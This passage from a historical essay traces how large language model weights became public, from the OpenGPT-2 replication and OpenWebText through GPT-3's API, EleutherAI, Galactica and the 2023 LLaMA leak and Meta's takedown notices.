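OpenAI had not released its training text, so the two graduates rebuilt it. They took a public archive of Reddit posts and collected every link with more than three upvotes. They dropped videos and other files without usable text, and they excluded Wikipedia because several standard tests use its articles. Software then extracted the text from each page and kept what was in English. To remove near-duplicates, they broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded documents that overlapped too much with others. They also removed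 anything shorter than 128 tokens, since very short pages tended to be incoherent.

They could not check these choices against OpenAI's. OpenAI later published a sample of 260,000 documents, some as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024. The graduates' documents had no upper limit on length.

The computing would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, the same amount Howard had estimated for one training run the day after OpenAI's announcement. Google supplied it free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, the programme that had given Leahy his chips. Google's cloud staff had also helped the Grover team with its computing. Google knew some of the people who could replicate GPT-2 because researchers without money came to it for chips, while OpenAI had no list of such people. Gokaslan and colleagues noted that Google's support did not imply endorsement of their views.

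Some early readers remembered a first version of the post that put the total at $500,000, including the trial runs needed to find good settings. The $50,000 figure covers a single run. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the graduates' statement that they barely changed Grover's settings. If the $500,000 figure is right, copying the model cost much more than they suggested, and it looked cheap only because the computing was donated.

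The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue of failures in AI systems, classifies the episode as "model theft" in *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023). This is misleading, because the graduates trained their own weights. All they took from OpenAI was its published paper and the program for splitting text into tokens that it had released with the smaller models.

### How close the copy came

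Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their model and GPT-2 had "similar perplexities over most datasets." Leahy's copy had performed far worse, although he wrote in his *Addendum* that he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI.

A researcher who had compiled two of the standard test collections judged OpenGPT-2's scores nearly equal to GPT-2's. The copy's scores were clearly better than those of the 774-million-parameter version, and about where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's ought to be. The researcher expected that OpenAI would see about as much variation if it retrained GPT-2 from a different random starting point. Others replied that most of the copy's scores were still a little worse than the original's.

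They also objected that perplexity measures only one thing. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as a model that could do many tasks without special training for them, such as choosing the missing noun in a passage from a children's book, where it reported a score of 93.3% against a previous record of 85.7%. The graduates did not show that their model could match results like these, so they did not demonstrate that they had reproduced everything in OpenAI's paper. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because it wrote fluent text, and perplexity is a reasonable guide to fluency, so the copy was probably close enough to pose the risk that worried OpenAI.

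### Was replication easy?

The graduates gave two reasons for publishing. One was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate. They had replicated it as master's students with no experience of language modelling, so they argued that an "overwhelming number" of other people could too.

The two graduates were right that a capable adversary could have copied the model. The count of more than five groups and the cost both support this. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the staged release had not been very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though she thought it might set a useful precedent, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

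But the replication was harder than "two students did it" suggests. Leahy was also a student with free Google chips, and the copy he made with his own training code was poor. Gokaslan and Cohen had two Brown faculty members as co-authors, and they had Grover's code, which had already trained a model of exactly this size on exactly this kind of chip. The difficulty was mostly in details that neither OpenAI's paper nor money supplied, and the Grover team had worked them out and published them. After that, replication was fairly easy for anyone who could get the computing power.

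OpenAI had not relied on replication being hard either. Its February announcement had conceded that others could do it, and the November version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* said more bluntly that keeping the largest model secret was not a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate it.

OpenAI sorted possible misusers into three tiers: curious or ideological people with few skills, people with moderate programming skills who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those that work for governments. Government-backed groups could train their own model. The other two tiers mostly could not, so they gained the most from a free download. The ease of replication therefore suggests that publication gave little to governments, but it is weak evidence that spammers gained little.

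### Did defenders need the model?

The graduates' other reason was that large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

The argument that detection researchers needed the model released is hard to reconcile with the graduates' claim that it was easy to replicate. If copying GPT-2 was easy, those researchers could have copied it themselves. If they couldn't, neither could many of the people they were defending against. Howard had suggested an answer in February, that defenders are often poorer than the attackers who matter most. That answer works if the main threat is a government, but not if it is a bored teenager or a small spam business.

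The evidence about detection came from the Grover paper, in which Zellers and colleagues trained various detectors on 5,000 articles written by Grover and 5,000 written by people, then had them classify new articles one at a time. The table shows each detector's accuracy when the largest version of Grover wrote the machine-written articles. Guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
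|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT, a Google model for analysing text | 355 million | 68.0% |
| FastText, which looks at short runs of words | 11 million | 63.8% |

Zellers and colleagues explained the result by the way these models choose words. When a model can pick any word with some probability of coming next, its text drifts further from human writing as the article gets longer. Programmers prevent this by excluding unlikely words, but people use such words now and then, so their complete absence is a clue that a machine wrote the text. Grover is well suited to detecting this absence because it can identify where its own list of likely words ends.

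The results are good evidence that a defender with only small models is at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence that the defender needs the attacker's model in particular. Grover could identify news articles by the full GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, although it had been trained only on its own articles, and more than 30 teams already had the largest Grover. Smaller models could also help if the defender had a few samples from the attacker's model. A detector trained on between 16 and 256 articles by the largest Grover, with the rest of its training set filled by articles from the 355-million-parameter version, reached about 78% accuracy. Without the extra articles, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

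OpenAI's own experiments further weakened the graduates' argument. OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook model that, like BERT, is designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised about 95% of the text from the full GPT-2 and did better than one built from a GPT-2 model of the same size. Training it required a large supply of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had been publishing samples from all four versions since May. Other researchers had also made progress without the full weights. One team's tool, GLTR, highlights words that a language model rates as unlikely, and it raised untrained people's success at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%.

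The weights still had some value to defenders. In OpenAI's tests, a detector trained on text generated with one common method of choosing words did no better than chance on text generated with another. An attacker who has the model can change the method or fine-tune the model, which a researcher with only someone else's samples cannot do. But by 22 August researchers could study both problems on the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. Cohen's argument would have been much stronger in February, when OpenAI had published only the smallest model, with 124 million parameters (117 million by its original count).

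The graduates probably did help defenders in one respect. They had built OpenWebText as a substitute for the text collection that OpenAI had declined to publish, and it was also instrumental in developing RoBERTa, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI's best detector, which was based on RoBERTa, therefore benefited from their work.

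### Whether the two sides talked

Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators to clarify details of the model and its evaluation. OpenAI had helped Leahy with similar questions in June, after he announced his plans publicly.

The two sides did have some contact. In the November version of its report, OpenAI thanked Cohen and Gokaslan, along with Leahy and Zellers, for feedback on earlier drafts. The acknowledgement is undated, so Cohen and Gokaslan may have sent their comments before they published the copy or in the weeks afterwards. Commenting on a draft about release strategy would at least have exposed them to OpenAI's reasoning. Leahy, however, had long conversations about whether to publish, and Gokaslan and colleagues mention no such conversations.

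It's unclear what such a conversation would have changed. Leahy had been persuaded by the case for a norm of caution, not by the danger of GPT-2 itself. OpenAI had also just announced, when it released the 774-million version, that it expected to publish the full model within months. The graduates mention that version in their post, so they could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI no longer thought the model very dangerous.

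If the graduates had imagined the vote that "The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends, they might well have won a vote on whether publishing a model like GPT-2 would do serious harm. Zellers had said in print that the danger was limited, Leahy had doubted it all along, and Hugging Face was holding back for other reasons. But the graduates would probably have lost a vote on whether to wait a few months for OpenAI's partners to finish their studies, because most of these people were already waiting. Waiting would also have done little harm, and the graduates had not shown that release was urgent.

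### OpenAI releases the original

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, 75 days after OpenGPT-2 appeared. OpenAI said that larger language models had come out since August but that it had kept to its original plan to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. It also published the findings behind its decision.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the study that most directly concerned the model's size. They gave the three largest GPT-2 models the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and each model wrote 300 continuations. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. About 200 people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The average combined rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 6.07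 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the full model received slightly more perfect scores (19 versus 14). Many readers could not follow the logic of the stories, and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written them. One reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter model noticed that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others explained away mistakes because the story sounded plausible to them.

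OpenAI said the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. This is sound reasoning about marginal risk, but staged release makes such an argument easier at every step. Because OpenAI had already published the 774-million version, it had to justify an increase of only 0.19 points. If it had gone straight from the 355-million version to the full model, it would have had to justify 0.84. A developer who always compares the next size with the last can reach almost any size without taking a step that looks large. The safeguard is to watch what people do with each version before releasing the next. OpenAI did so, although two and a half months is not long for a new kind of misuse to appear.

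Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute in California, studied deliberate abuse. Its researchers collected writings by white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each set. They had each copy continue a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, then compared the vocabulary and topics of the output with those of the collected writings. The copies quickly learned the language of their sources and mostly kept to their ideologies, though the white-supremacist copy's output attacked Christianity for a few lines before returning to its usual subject.

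OpenAI released the model despite direct evidence that people could put it to harmful use. The study did not test whether the text would persuade anybody, or whether it would be more useful to an extremist group than the manifestos the group already had. It also did not show that the full model was worse in this respect than the smaller ones, which were already public. It did show that fine-tuning made GPT-2's text much harder for Grover to detect. The researchers' one consolation was that Grover almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. If it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators would have reason to suspect the whole network.

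OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate, which the company did not think was enough to use it alone. It had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so people would have written more than four-fifths of the flagged posts. At 99.9%, it would flag about 100 machine posts and 10 human ones. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with information such as how quickly an account posts.

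Finally, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had monitored forums known for disinformation and organised hate, where people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It found no sign that they were writing the code to do it, and they seemed to understand little about machine learning. Their interest had declined by May, so OpenAI thought the publicity in February had prompted it. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring public forums was more likely to reveal amateurs than government agencies, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. It also had only 75 days to observe misuse of the graduates' copy, so its finding is weak evidence about later harm.

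### Did the copy end the restraint?

The copy ended the collective restraint in the literal sense. On 20 August OpenAI could still write that nobody had published a model of this size, but the two graduates published theirs two days later.

The copy probably did not end OpenAI's own restraint. Before it appeared, OpenAI had announced that it planned to publish within a few months, and it did so two and a half months later. If the copy had forced the release, OpenAI would probably have published sooner than planned or said that further delay was pointless. Instead, it waited for its partners, whose papers on credibility and extremism are dated October. The delay was meant to allow time for such studies, and it continued to do so after the copy came out.

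OpenAI announced its plan on 20 August, before the graduates published their copy, so the plan cannot be an excuse made up afterwards. OpenAI did have a motive to present its release as planned, since a company doesn't like to admit that two graduates overtook it. At most, it may have known by then that a copy was coming and set its schedule accordingly, since it was in touch with several replicators and had concluded that secrecy would not work for long. If so, the prospect of replication shortened the delay, and would have done so whether or not these two graduates published.

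In early 2025, OpenAI and Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, disagreed about how deliberate the whole schedule had been. OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with excessive caution because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage replied that no such assumption was involved, and that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Both had an interest in their accounts, since OpenAI was explaining a policy of releasing models and learning from their use, and Brundage was defending his own work. The record from May 2019 onwards fits Brundage's account, because OpenAI said it would publish each size in turn and did so. The record is less clear for February, when OpenAI had not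 yet announced such a plan.

The copy therefore made a model of about GPT-2's quality available at most 75 days earlier, at the end of a 264-day delay. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users better control over what it wrote. Without the copy, anyone who wanted a large text generator and did not mind which one would have had to wait only a few weeks.

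CTRL gives some indication of what happened to the norm that Leahy had wanted to protect. Salesforce published the model rather than withholding it, and included an analysis of its possible effects on society. The decision followed a review process that grew out of work by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups. Other developers could assess a model before release, as OpenAI had, without the long delay. Assessment had always been the easier part of OpenAI's example to copy, because a laboratory loses much less by assessing a model than by letting rivals publish first. There is no sign that OpenGPT-2 was the deciding factor.

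The graduates' dataset, OpenWebText, had a more lasting effect than their model. OpenAI released the original model's weights 75 days after the graduates published their copy, but it never released the training text or training code, so people who wanted to train a similar model needed a substitute. Gokaslan said in 2023 that OpenWebText had become "a de facto industry standard" for this reason. From February into April of that year, it was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, with a peak of about 1.2 million downloads in a month.

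## Controlled access spreads, and LLaMA leaks within a week (2020 to March 2023)

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3, a far stronger model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and, unlike with GPT-2, planned no staged release.

### GPT-3 and the volunteers who wanted to copy it

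OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. Models of this size were so expensive to run that few people outside large companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model, but could not recall published weights. It reviewed each customer's product before launch and promised to end access for anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (campaigns that pretend to be spontaneous public opinion).

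The API also let OpenAI see how people used the model. Two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

Large companies mostly restricted access to their models as much or more. In Solaiman's timeline, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while stronger ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and its sister company DeepMind often published a paper about a model without letting outsiders use it. By 2022, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), it was normal to train a large language model and publish a paper about it without releasing the model.

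In 2019 Hugging Face had held back partly because it expected OpenAI to publish soon. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, not in stages that ended with publication, so people who wanted a similar model on their own machines had no release to wait for. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It grew into the research group EleutherAI, which published a training dataset called the Pile at the end of 2020, the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

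Leahy was the student who had decided a year earlier not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The two decisions are more consistent than they look. He had never thought GPT-2 very dangerous, and he held it back so that a laboratory that asked for time would get it. With GPT-3, OpenAI was selling access rather than asking for time, and it gave no sign that it would release the weights. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* compared the industry's caution to security theatre, because a company loses little by keeping its model behind a paid API and calling that a contribution to safety.

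The essay makes three arguments for release. First, some safety research needs the weights, particularly research on what happens inside a model, and researchers should do it before models become truly dangerous. Second, GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size would not cause one. Third, machine-written propaganda exploits weaknesses in how societies decide what to believe, and those weaknesses need fixing whether or not anyone publishes a model. Hugh Zhang had made much the same argument in 2019, also using Photoshop as the example.

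EleutherAI's third argument, the one most relevant to withholding, was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, which showed that the method was simple and mostly a matter of money. It also thought that the most dangerous 1% of actors would do more than 99% of the harm. Those actors could pay for their own model, so keeping the weights from everyone else would achieve almost nothing.

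The evidence EleutherAI gave for this is mixed. It listed six large models from other developers, but all six came from companies or well-funded institutes, and two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were smaller than GPT-3 and predated it. EleutherAI also said that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, just about anyone could, but after a year and a half the volunteers had a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Rich actors could clearly copy GPT-3, but most people could not. The argument depends on the assumption that the people who could not would have done little harm with it, and EleutherAI offered no data to support that.

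Leahy also told VentureBeat, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that convincing digital text was getting cheaper and that the trend would continue whether or not EleutherAI released a model. He may well have been right. But every group able to replicate a model can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, the model comes out because each expected somebody else to publish.

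EleutherAI accepted that some models should stay unpublished, but it disagreed with OpenAI about where the danger began. It would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, because nobody could know what such a system might do.

### Galactica lasts three days

Meta was more open than its large competitors. In 2022 it shared OPT-175B, a language model of GPT-3's size, with researchers who applied for it. That November it released Galactica, a model trained on text that included 48 million scientific papers. Anyone could download it or try it in a public demo.

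Users soon got the demo to cite papers that did not exist and to describe the benefits of eating crushed glass. Critics called it unethical and dangerous, and Meta closed the demo after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false statements, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

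Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that the model's code was still available to anyone. The complaints were mostly about the demo presenting fluent nonsense as science, so closing it addressed them, but people who had the model could still produce the same nonsense.

Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's developers, later blamed haste. A team of eight, far smaller than those at other laboratories, had built the model and released a demo of the raw version without checks. Willison (2023) quotes him admitting that they had lost sight of the obvious. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect and that its next models had benefited from the lesson (*What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023)).

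### LLaMA and its gate

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. By Meta's measurements, the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on many tests although it was less than a tenth of the size. Meta did this by training smaller models on more text, 1.4 trillion tokens for the two largest. A small model that performs like a big one is cheap to run, which helped the researchers Meta had in mind but also made it harder to control who used it.

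Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered access to the weights case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Meta said these terms were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The restrictions covered only the finished weights. Meta published the technical paper and code, and it had trained LLaMA only on publicly available text, so a well-funded laboratory could have replicated the model without breaking any promise.

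LeCun gave a blunter reason when somebody asked why researchers had to fill in a form. He replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, meaning Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. That backlash explains why Meta did not repeat Galactica's open release, but Meta had already used a similar application process for OPT-175B before Galactica came out. Its spokesperson also told Vice, for *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that the company had shared LLaMA in the same way as earlier models.

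Meta's researchers in Paris had wanted to release the model, then called Genesis, as open source, but the company's legal and policy teams objected, according to The New York Times (2023). Those teams reminded Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, of the years of criticism over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned him that an open release could attract regulators who were already watching Meta. LeCun argued that openness would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up with OpenAI. After a meeting in late January, Zuckerberg wanted a project out fast. Limiting the release to approved researchers looks like a compromise, though the newspaper does not describe it as one.

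None of these reasons required anyone at Meta to believe that publishing LLaMA's weights would do serious harm. Some staff did raise that possibility, but they also worried about who would take the blame. The access restriction is therefore weak evidence of how Meta judged the danger.

Meta's restrictions on access were not part of any common arrangement either. Several groups were publishing large models openly. More than a thousand researchers in a collaboration called BigScience built BLOOM, which had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and which anyone could download under a licence that restricted harmful uses. The developers of models that performed as well as LLaMA, chiefly OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, all withheld their weights, so there was collective restraint in that narrow sense. But each company had its own commercial reasons, and as Solaiman observed that same month, there was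 no standards body to form a consensus.

In 2019 other laboratories consciously limited themselves to the sizes of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released, and at least one student changed his plans because of what OpenAI was attempting. Nobody was holding back because of Meta in February 2023. The leak undid Meta's restrictions on access and gave the public a kind of model that every company able to build one had so far withheld.

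### How the weights got out

When Meta approved an applicant, it sent that person a download link of their own. The link fetched the files straight from Meta's servers.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user called "llamanon" posted a link to a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a discussion of role-playing with chatbots. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post on Thursday evening, Indian time, but CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) both give Friday.

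Someone then proposed a change to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The change would have added the torrent, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. It also included the application form, apparently as a joke about having to apply.

The leaker had mistakenly left the download link Meta had sent them in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn (2023), found it while waiting for the torrent, which would have taken more than 16 hours. The link still worked and delivered the weights at up to 220 megabytes a second, and within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model.

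Presser publicised the leak by publishing a short script that used the leaker's link to download all four models. In his notes to the script, *llama-dl*, he conceded that knowingly using somebody else's private link might be illegal, but he thought Meta would not pursue people for using something it advertised as open source. Meta had encouraged people to see LLaMA that way. It had announced that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, and LeCun had written that the research community would get the models under GPL v3, a standard open-source licence, although the weights had a non-commercial one.

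The four models totaled about 235 gigabytes. Presser's script downloaded them in 19 minutes, while the torrent would have taken about six hours at the speed it was then running.

Meta closed the link within two hours, at 2:43 a.m. US Central time according to an early version of *llama-dl*, most likely on Sunday 5 March. Presser, who was at a party with friends, at first accepted that it was over, but then went down to the basement to copy the files to an online storage service. Most such services charge by the gigabyte for downloads, which for a popular model would have cost him thousands of dollars. He had run into this problem when he tried to distribute GPT-2 for an earlier project, so he used a service that does not charge for downloads. By 3:58 a.m. his script was fetching the weights from his own copy. The gap was 75 minutes according to the notes, though Presser later remembered it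 as 90.

His announcement received more than 140,000 views within days, and he assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models.

Meta could close the link because it ran the server, but this didn't affect the torrent. As Presser pointed out, anyone willing to wait could still get the files. The person who posted the torrent therefore made the decisive difference to access. Presser saved determined people only a few hours, though he made a larger difference for curious people who might never have visited 4chan or set up a torrent.

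The leaked files were genuine. BitTorrent identifies each piece of a file by a digital fingerprint, and when Presser loaded the files from Meta's server into a torrent program, the program recognised them as complete copies of the leaked ones. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer who could compare the leaked model with the official one, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

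The leaker's identity is less clear. Presser doubted that it was a Meta employee, because the link had gone to an approved outsider. He expected Meta to find the person by checking the link against its records. That would show which applicant had received the link, but not necessarily who had uploaded the files, since a colleague or an intruder could have done so. Meta declined to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin.

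Meta did not deny the leak either. Its spokesperson said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Meanwhile, the company sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta was now in "the worst place of all", because the general public still had little access while every malicious actor who looked for the model could get it. He was right about one harm of a leak, because the restrictions now mainly kept out people who respected the licence, such as companies and researchers still waiting for approval.

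### Getting the model to work

LLaMA was hard to use even after downloading it. Stella Biderman, by then the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that the computing power it needed would be the "number one constraint" on its use. The 65-billion-parameter version normally needed a server with eight expensive processors. LLaMA also hadn't been trained for conversation, so it continued whatever text it was given and did not reliably answer questions.

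Both obstacles shrank quickly. Users stored each weight with fewer digits, which reduces the memory a model needs but makes it somewhat less accurate. One user reported running the largest version on a single rented processor for about $1.50 an hour. Others ran the smallest version on a gaming graphics card, and one ran it on an ordinary desktop processor.

Many of the first users also thought LLaMA was bad. Presser traced this to the settings Meta's program used to pick each token. The "temperature" was 0.8, which Presser thought allowed too many unlikely choices, and there was no penalty for repetition, so the model tended to repeat itself. Presser changed these settings, published the result, and found that LLaMA came close to GPT-3. This probably made more difference than his faster download, because people who could already get the weights had been giving up on them.

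### "Everyone used to say the same thing"

Unlike the person who posted the torrent, Presser explained his reasons at length. He thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He believed that using a language model for harm took talent, dedication and time, which bad actors usually lacked. He could imagine machines telephoning elderly people all day to trick them out of their savings, but he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

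He also wrote that people were calling the LLaMA leak dangerous just as they had called the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 dangerous in 2019. Four years later, he argued, hardly anyone cared about GPT-2, and it "certainly didn't cause wide-scale societal harm". He doubted that LLaMA would either.

OpenAI's grand claims about the withheld GPT-2 had also drawn Presser to machine learning, as they had drawn Leahy. Presser went on to help start EleutherAI and compiled one of its training datasets. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 thus helped to recruit at least two of the people who later worked to make large models public.

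The comparison is a weak argument about LLaMA. It shows that one warning was premature, which should lower confidence in the next warning from the same people. But LLaMA was far more capable, and the absence of harm from a weaker model is little evidence of what a stronger one will do. Each harmless release also makes the argument more persuasive, so it will be most persuasive just before the first release that does real damage. Presser partly saw this. Asked to compare models with nuclear weapons in a basement, he would answer, "No, but we're not there yet", and he thought the technology might become dangerous within the next ten years.

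Leahy had concluded the opposite in 2019, that researchers should practise holding back on harmless models. Presser preferred to wait until the danger was visible. Waiting is reasonable only if people will recognise the danger before somebody posts the weights, and if they have not become so used to releasing models that they post the weights anyway.

When Presser copied the files, he suspected that LLaMA was much weaker than OpenAI's models. He was unimpressed that the 30-billion-parameter version (33 billion by Meta's count, which the folder names round down) seemed unable to identify Captain Picard. Within about a day he had fixed the settings and was telling The Verge that everybody now had a GPT-3 at home. He had decided that publication was safe before he knew how good the model was, and he kept the copy online after he found out. His general view of the risks might have led him to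 the same decision even if he had known from the start.

### Four thousand recipients

The New York Times reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests. The formula behind the unilateralist's curse also works for leaks, if p is the chance that a given recipient passes the weights on. Suppose that each of the 4,000 was 99.9% certain to keep them private, and that they acted independently:

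1 − (1 − 0.001)^4000 = 98%

If each of the 4,000 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, a leak would be almost certain, even though 3,996 of them would be expected not to leak it. At a 1 in 5,800 chance per person, the overall chance of a leak would be even. To keep it below 10%, Meta would have needed recipients who each had less than a 1 in 38,000 chance of leaking.

| Recipients | 0.01% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
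|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 400 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The top row is roughly the position of the Grover team, which sent its largest model to more than 30 research groups in 2019. The bottom row is Meta's position if all 4,000 people had their links by 3 March, which nobody has established. The New York Times gave the total without a date, and Meta had been approving people for only a week. With 400 recipients, a 0.1% chance of each one leaking the model would have meant about a one-in-three chance of a leak. More people could also have had access than Meta approved, because an applicant in a university group would naturally share the files with colleagues.

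Lowering the average chance that a recipient leaks the model is also a misleading goal, because one determined leaker is enough even if the other 3,999 people on the list are completely trustworthy. Meta checked applicants' affiliations and purposes, which can exclude a spammer but would not identify a respectable graduate student who thinks all models should be free. The personal links presumably deterred some people, since they made a leak traceable. But they deter only people who know about them and care, and this leaker left the link in the torrent.

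The formula is the same as for the curse, but a leaker, unlike the actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model, need not believe that release does any good. They may want to amuse a forum, annoy a large company or spare their friends an application form, or they may be careless with a link. Discussing the evidence with them, or asking them to imagine a vote among the other recipients, would help only if they cared whether release was a good idea. Presser fits the curse better, since he judged that publication was good for the world and said why.

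If each recipient had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, cutting the list from 4,000 to 400 would still have left a one-in-three chance of a leak, whereas sending no copies would have nearly removed the risk. Vice called the LLaMA leak the first time that a major technology company's proprietary model had reached the public, so GPT-3's weights had apparently stayed inside OpenAI for nearly three years. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme alone, but that number did not affect the safety of the weights because none of the applicants would receive a copy. The drawback was that outsiders could not freely examine or alter the model, and letting them do so was much of the reason for Meta's release.

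### Trust between companies and researchers

Biderman criticised the leak, although she had more reason than most to welcome an open LLaMA. EleutherAI existed because companies kept such models to themselves, and she later told the US Senate that the non-release of GPT-3 had stifled research on what such models could do and how they were biased. But she told The Verge that if people do not respect good-faith attempts to share technology within legal and ethical limits, the relationship between the public and researchers becomes more adversarial and it gets "harder for people to release things".

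EleutherAI had trained its own models and broken no agreement. A leak makes companies less willing to share weights with researchers who promise not to pass them on. Replication does not have this effect, because an outsider who replicates a model gives its maker no new reason to distrust those researchers. The graduates who published OpenGPT-2 in 2019 took away some of OpenAI's control over timing, but they did not make it riskier for OpenAI to share the original with partners.

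At the end of March 2023, Bloomberg, the financial data firm, announced a language model for finance and withheld its weights, citing the risk of a leak. *BloombergGPT* (2023) explains that people can extract parts of a model's training text from its weights, that Bloomberg had trained this model on decades of proprietary data, and that even giving access only to selected researchers does not guarantee against a leak. The paper does not mention the LLaMA leak, and a company that sells data would probably have withheld the weights anyway. Five days after the LLaMA leak, Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta, the company Biderman's warning most directly concerned, would continue its open research.

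## Meta tries takedowns, then releases Llama 2 openly (March to July 2023)

Meta could close its own server and ask other companies to take files off theirs, but neither step could stop the torrent, which had no central server to shut down. To end the circulation, Meta would have had to find everyone with a copy, in every country, and make them delete it. Presser had written "The torrent isn't going anywhere" when he published his script under the name shawwn.

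### The copyright notices

Within days of the leak, Meta demanded the removal of at least one online copy. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made that demand public and warned users not to upload the weights, Vice reported.

On 20 March 2023, Meta next asked GitHub to remove Presser's script, *llama-dl*, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. Meta (2023) sent the notice through a contractor, OpSec Online. The contractor named only Presser's project but added that, judging by the copies it had looked at, all or most of the copies other users had made were infringing too. When a project has more than a hundred copies, GitHub applies such a claim to all of them, so it acted against 403 projects at once.

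Those projects contained instructions for downloading LLaMA, but the weights were stored on a separate service. Removing the instructions made the model harder to find for people who had not heard of the torrent, but by then the weights had been public for 17 days.

Presser contested the removal. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised Business Insider's reporting, he argued that the material did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action.

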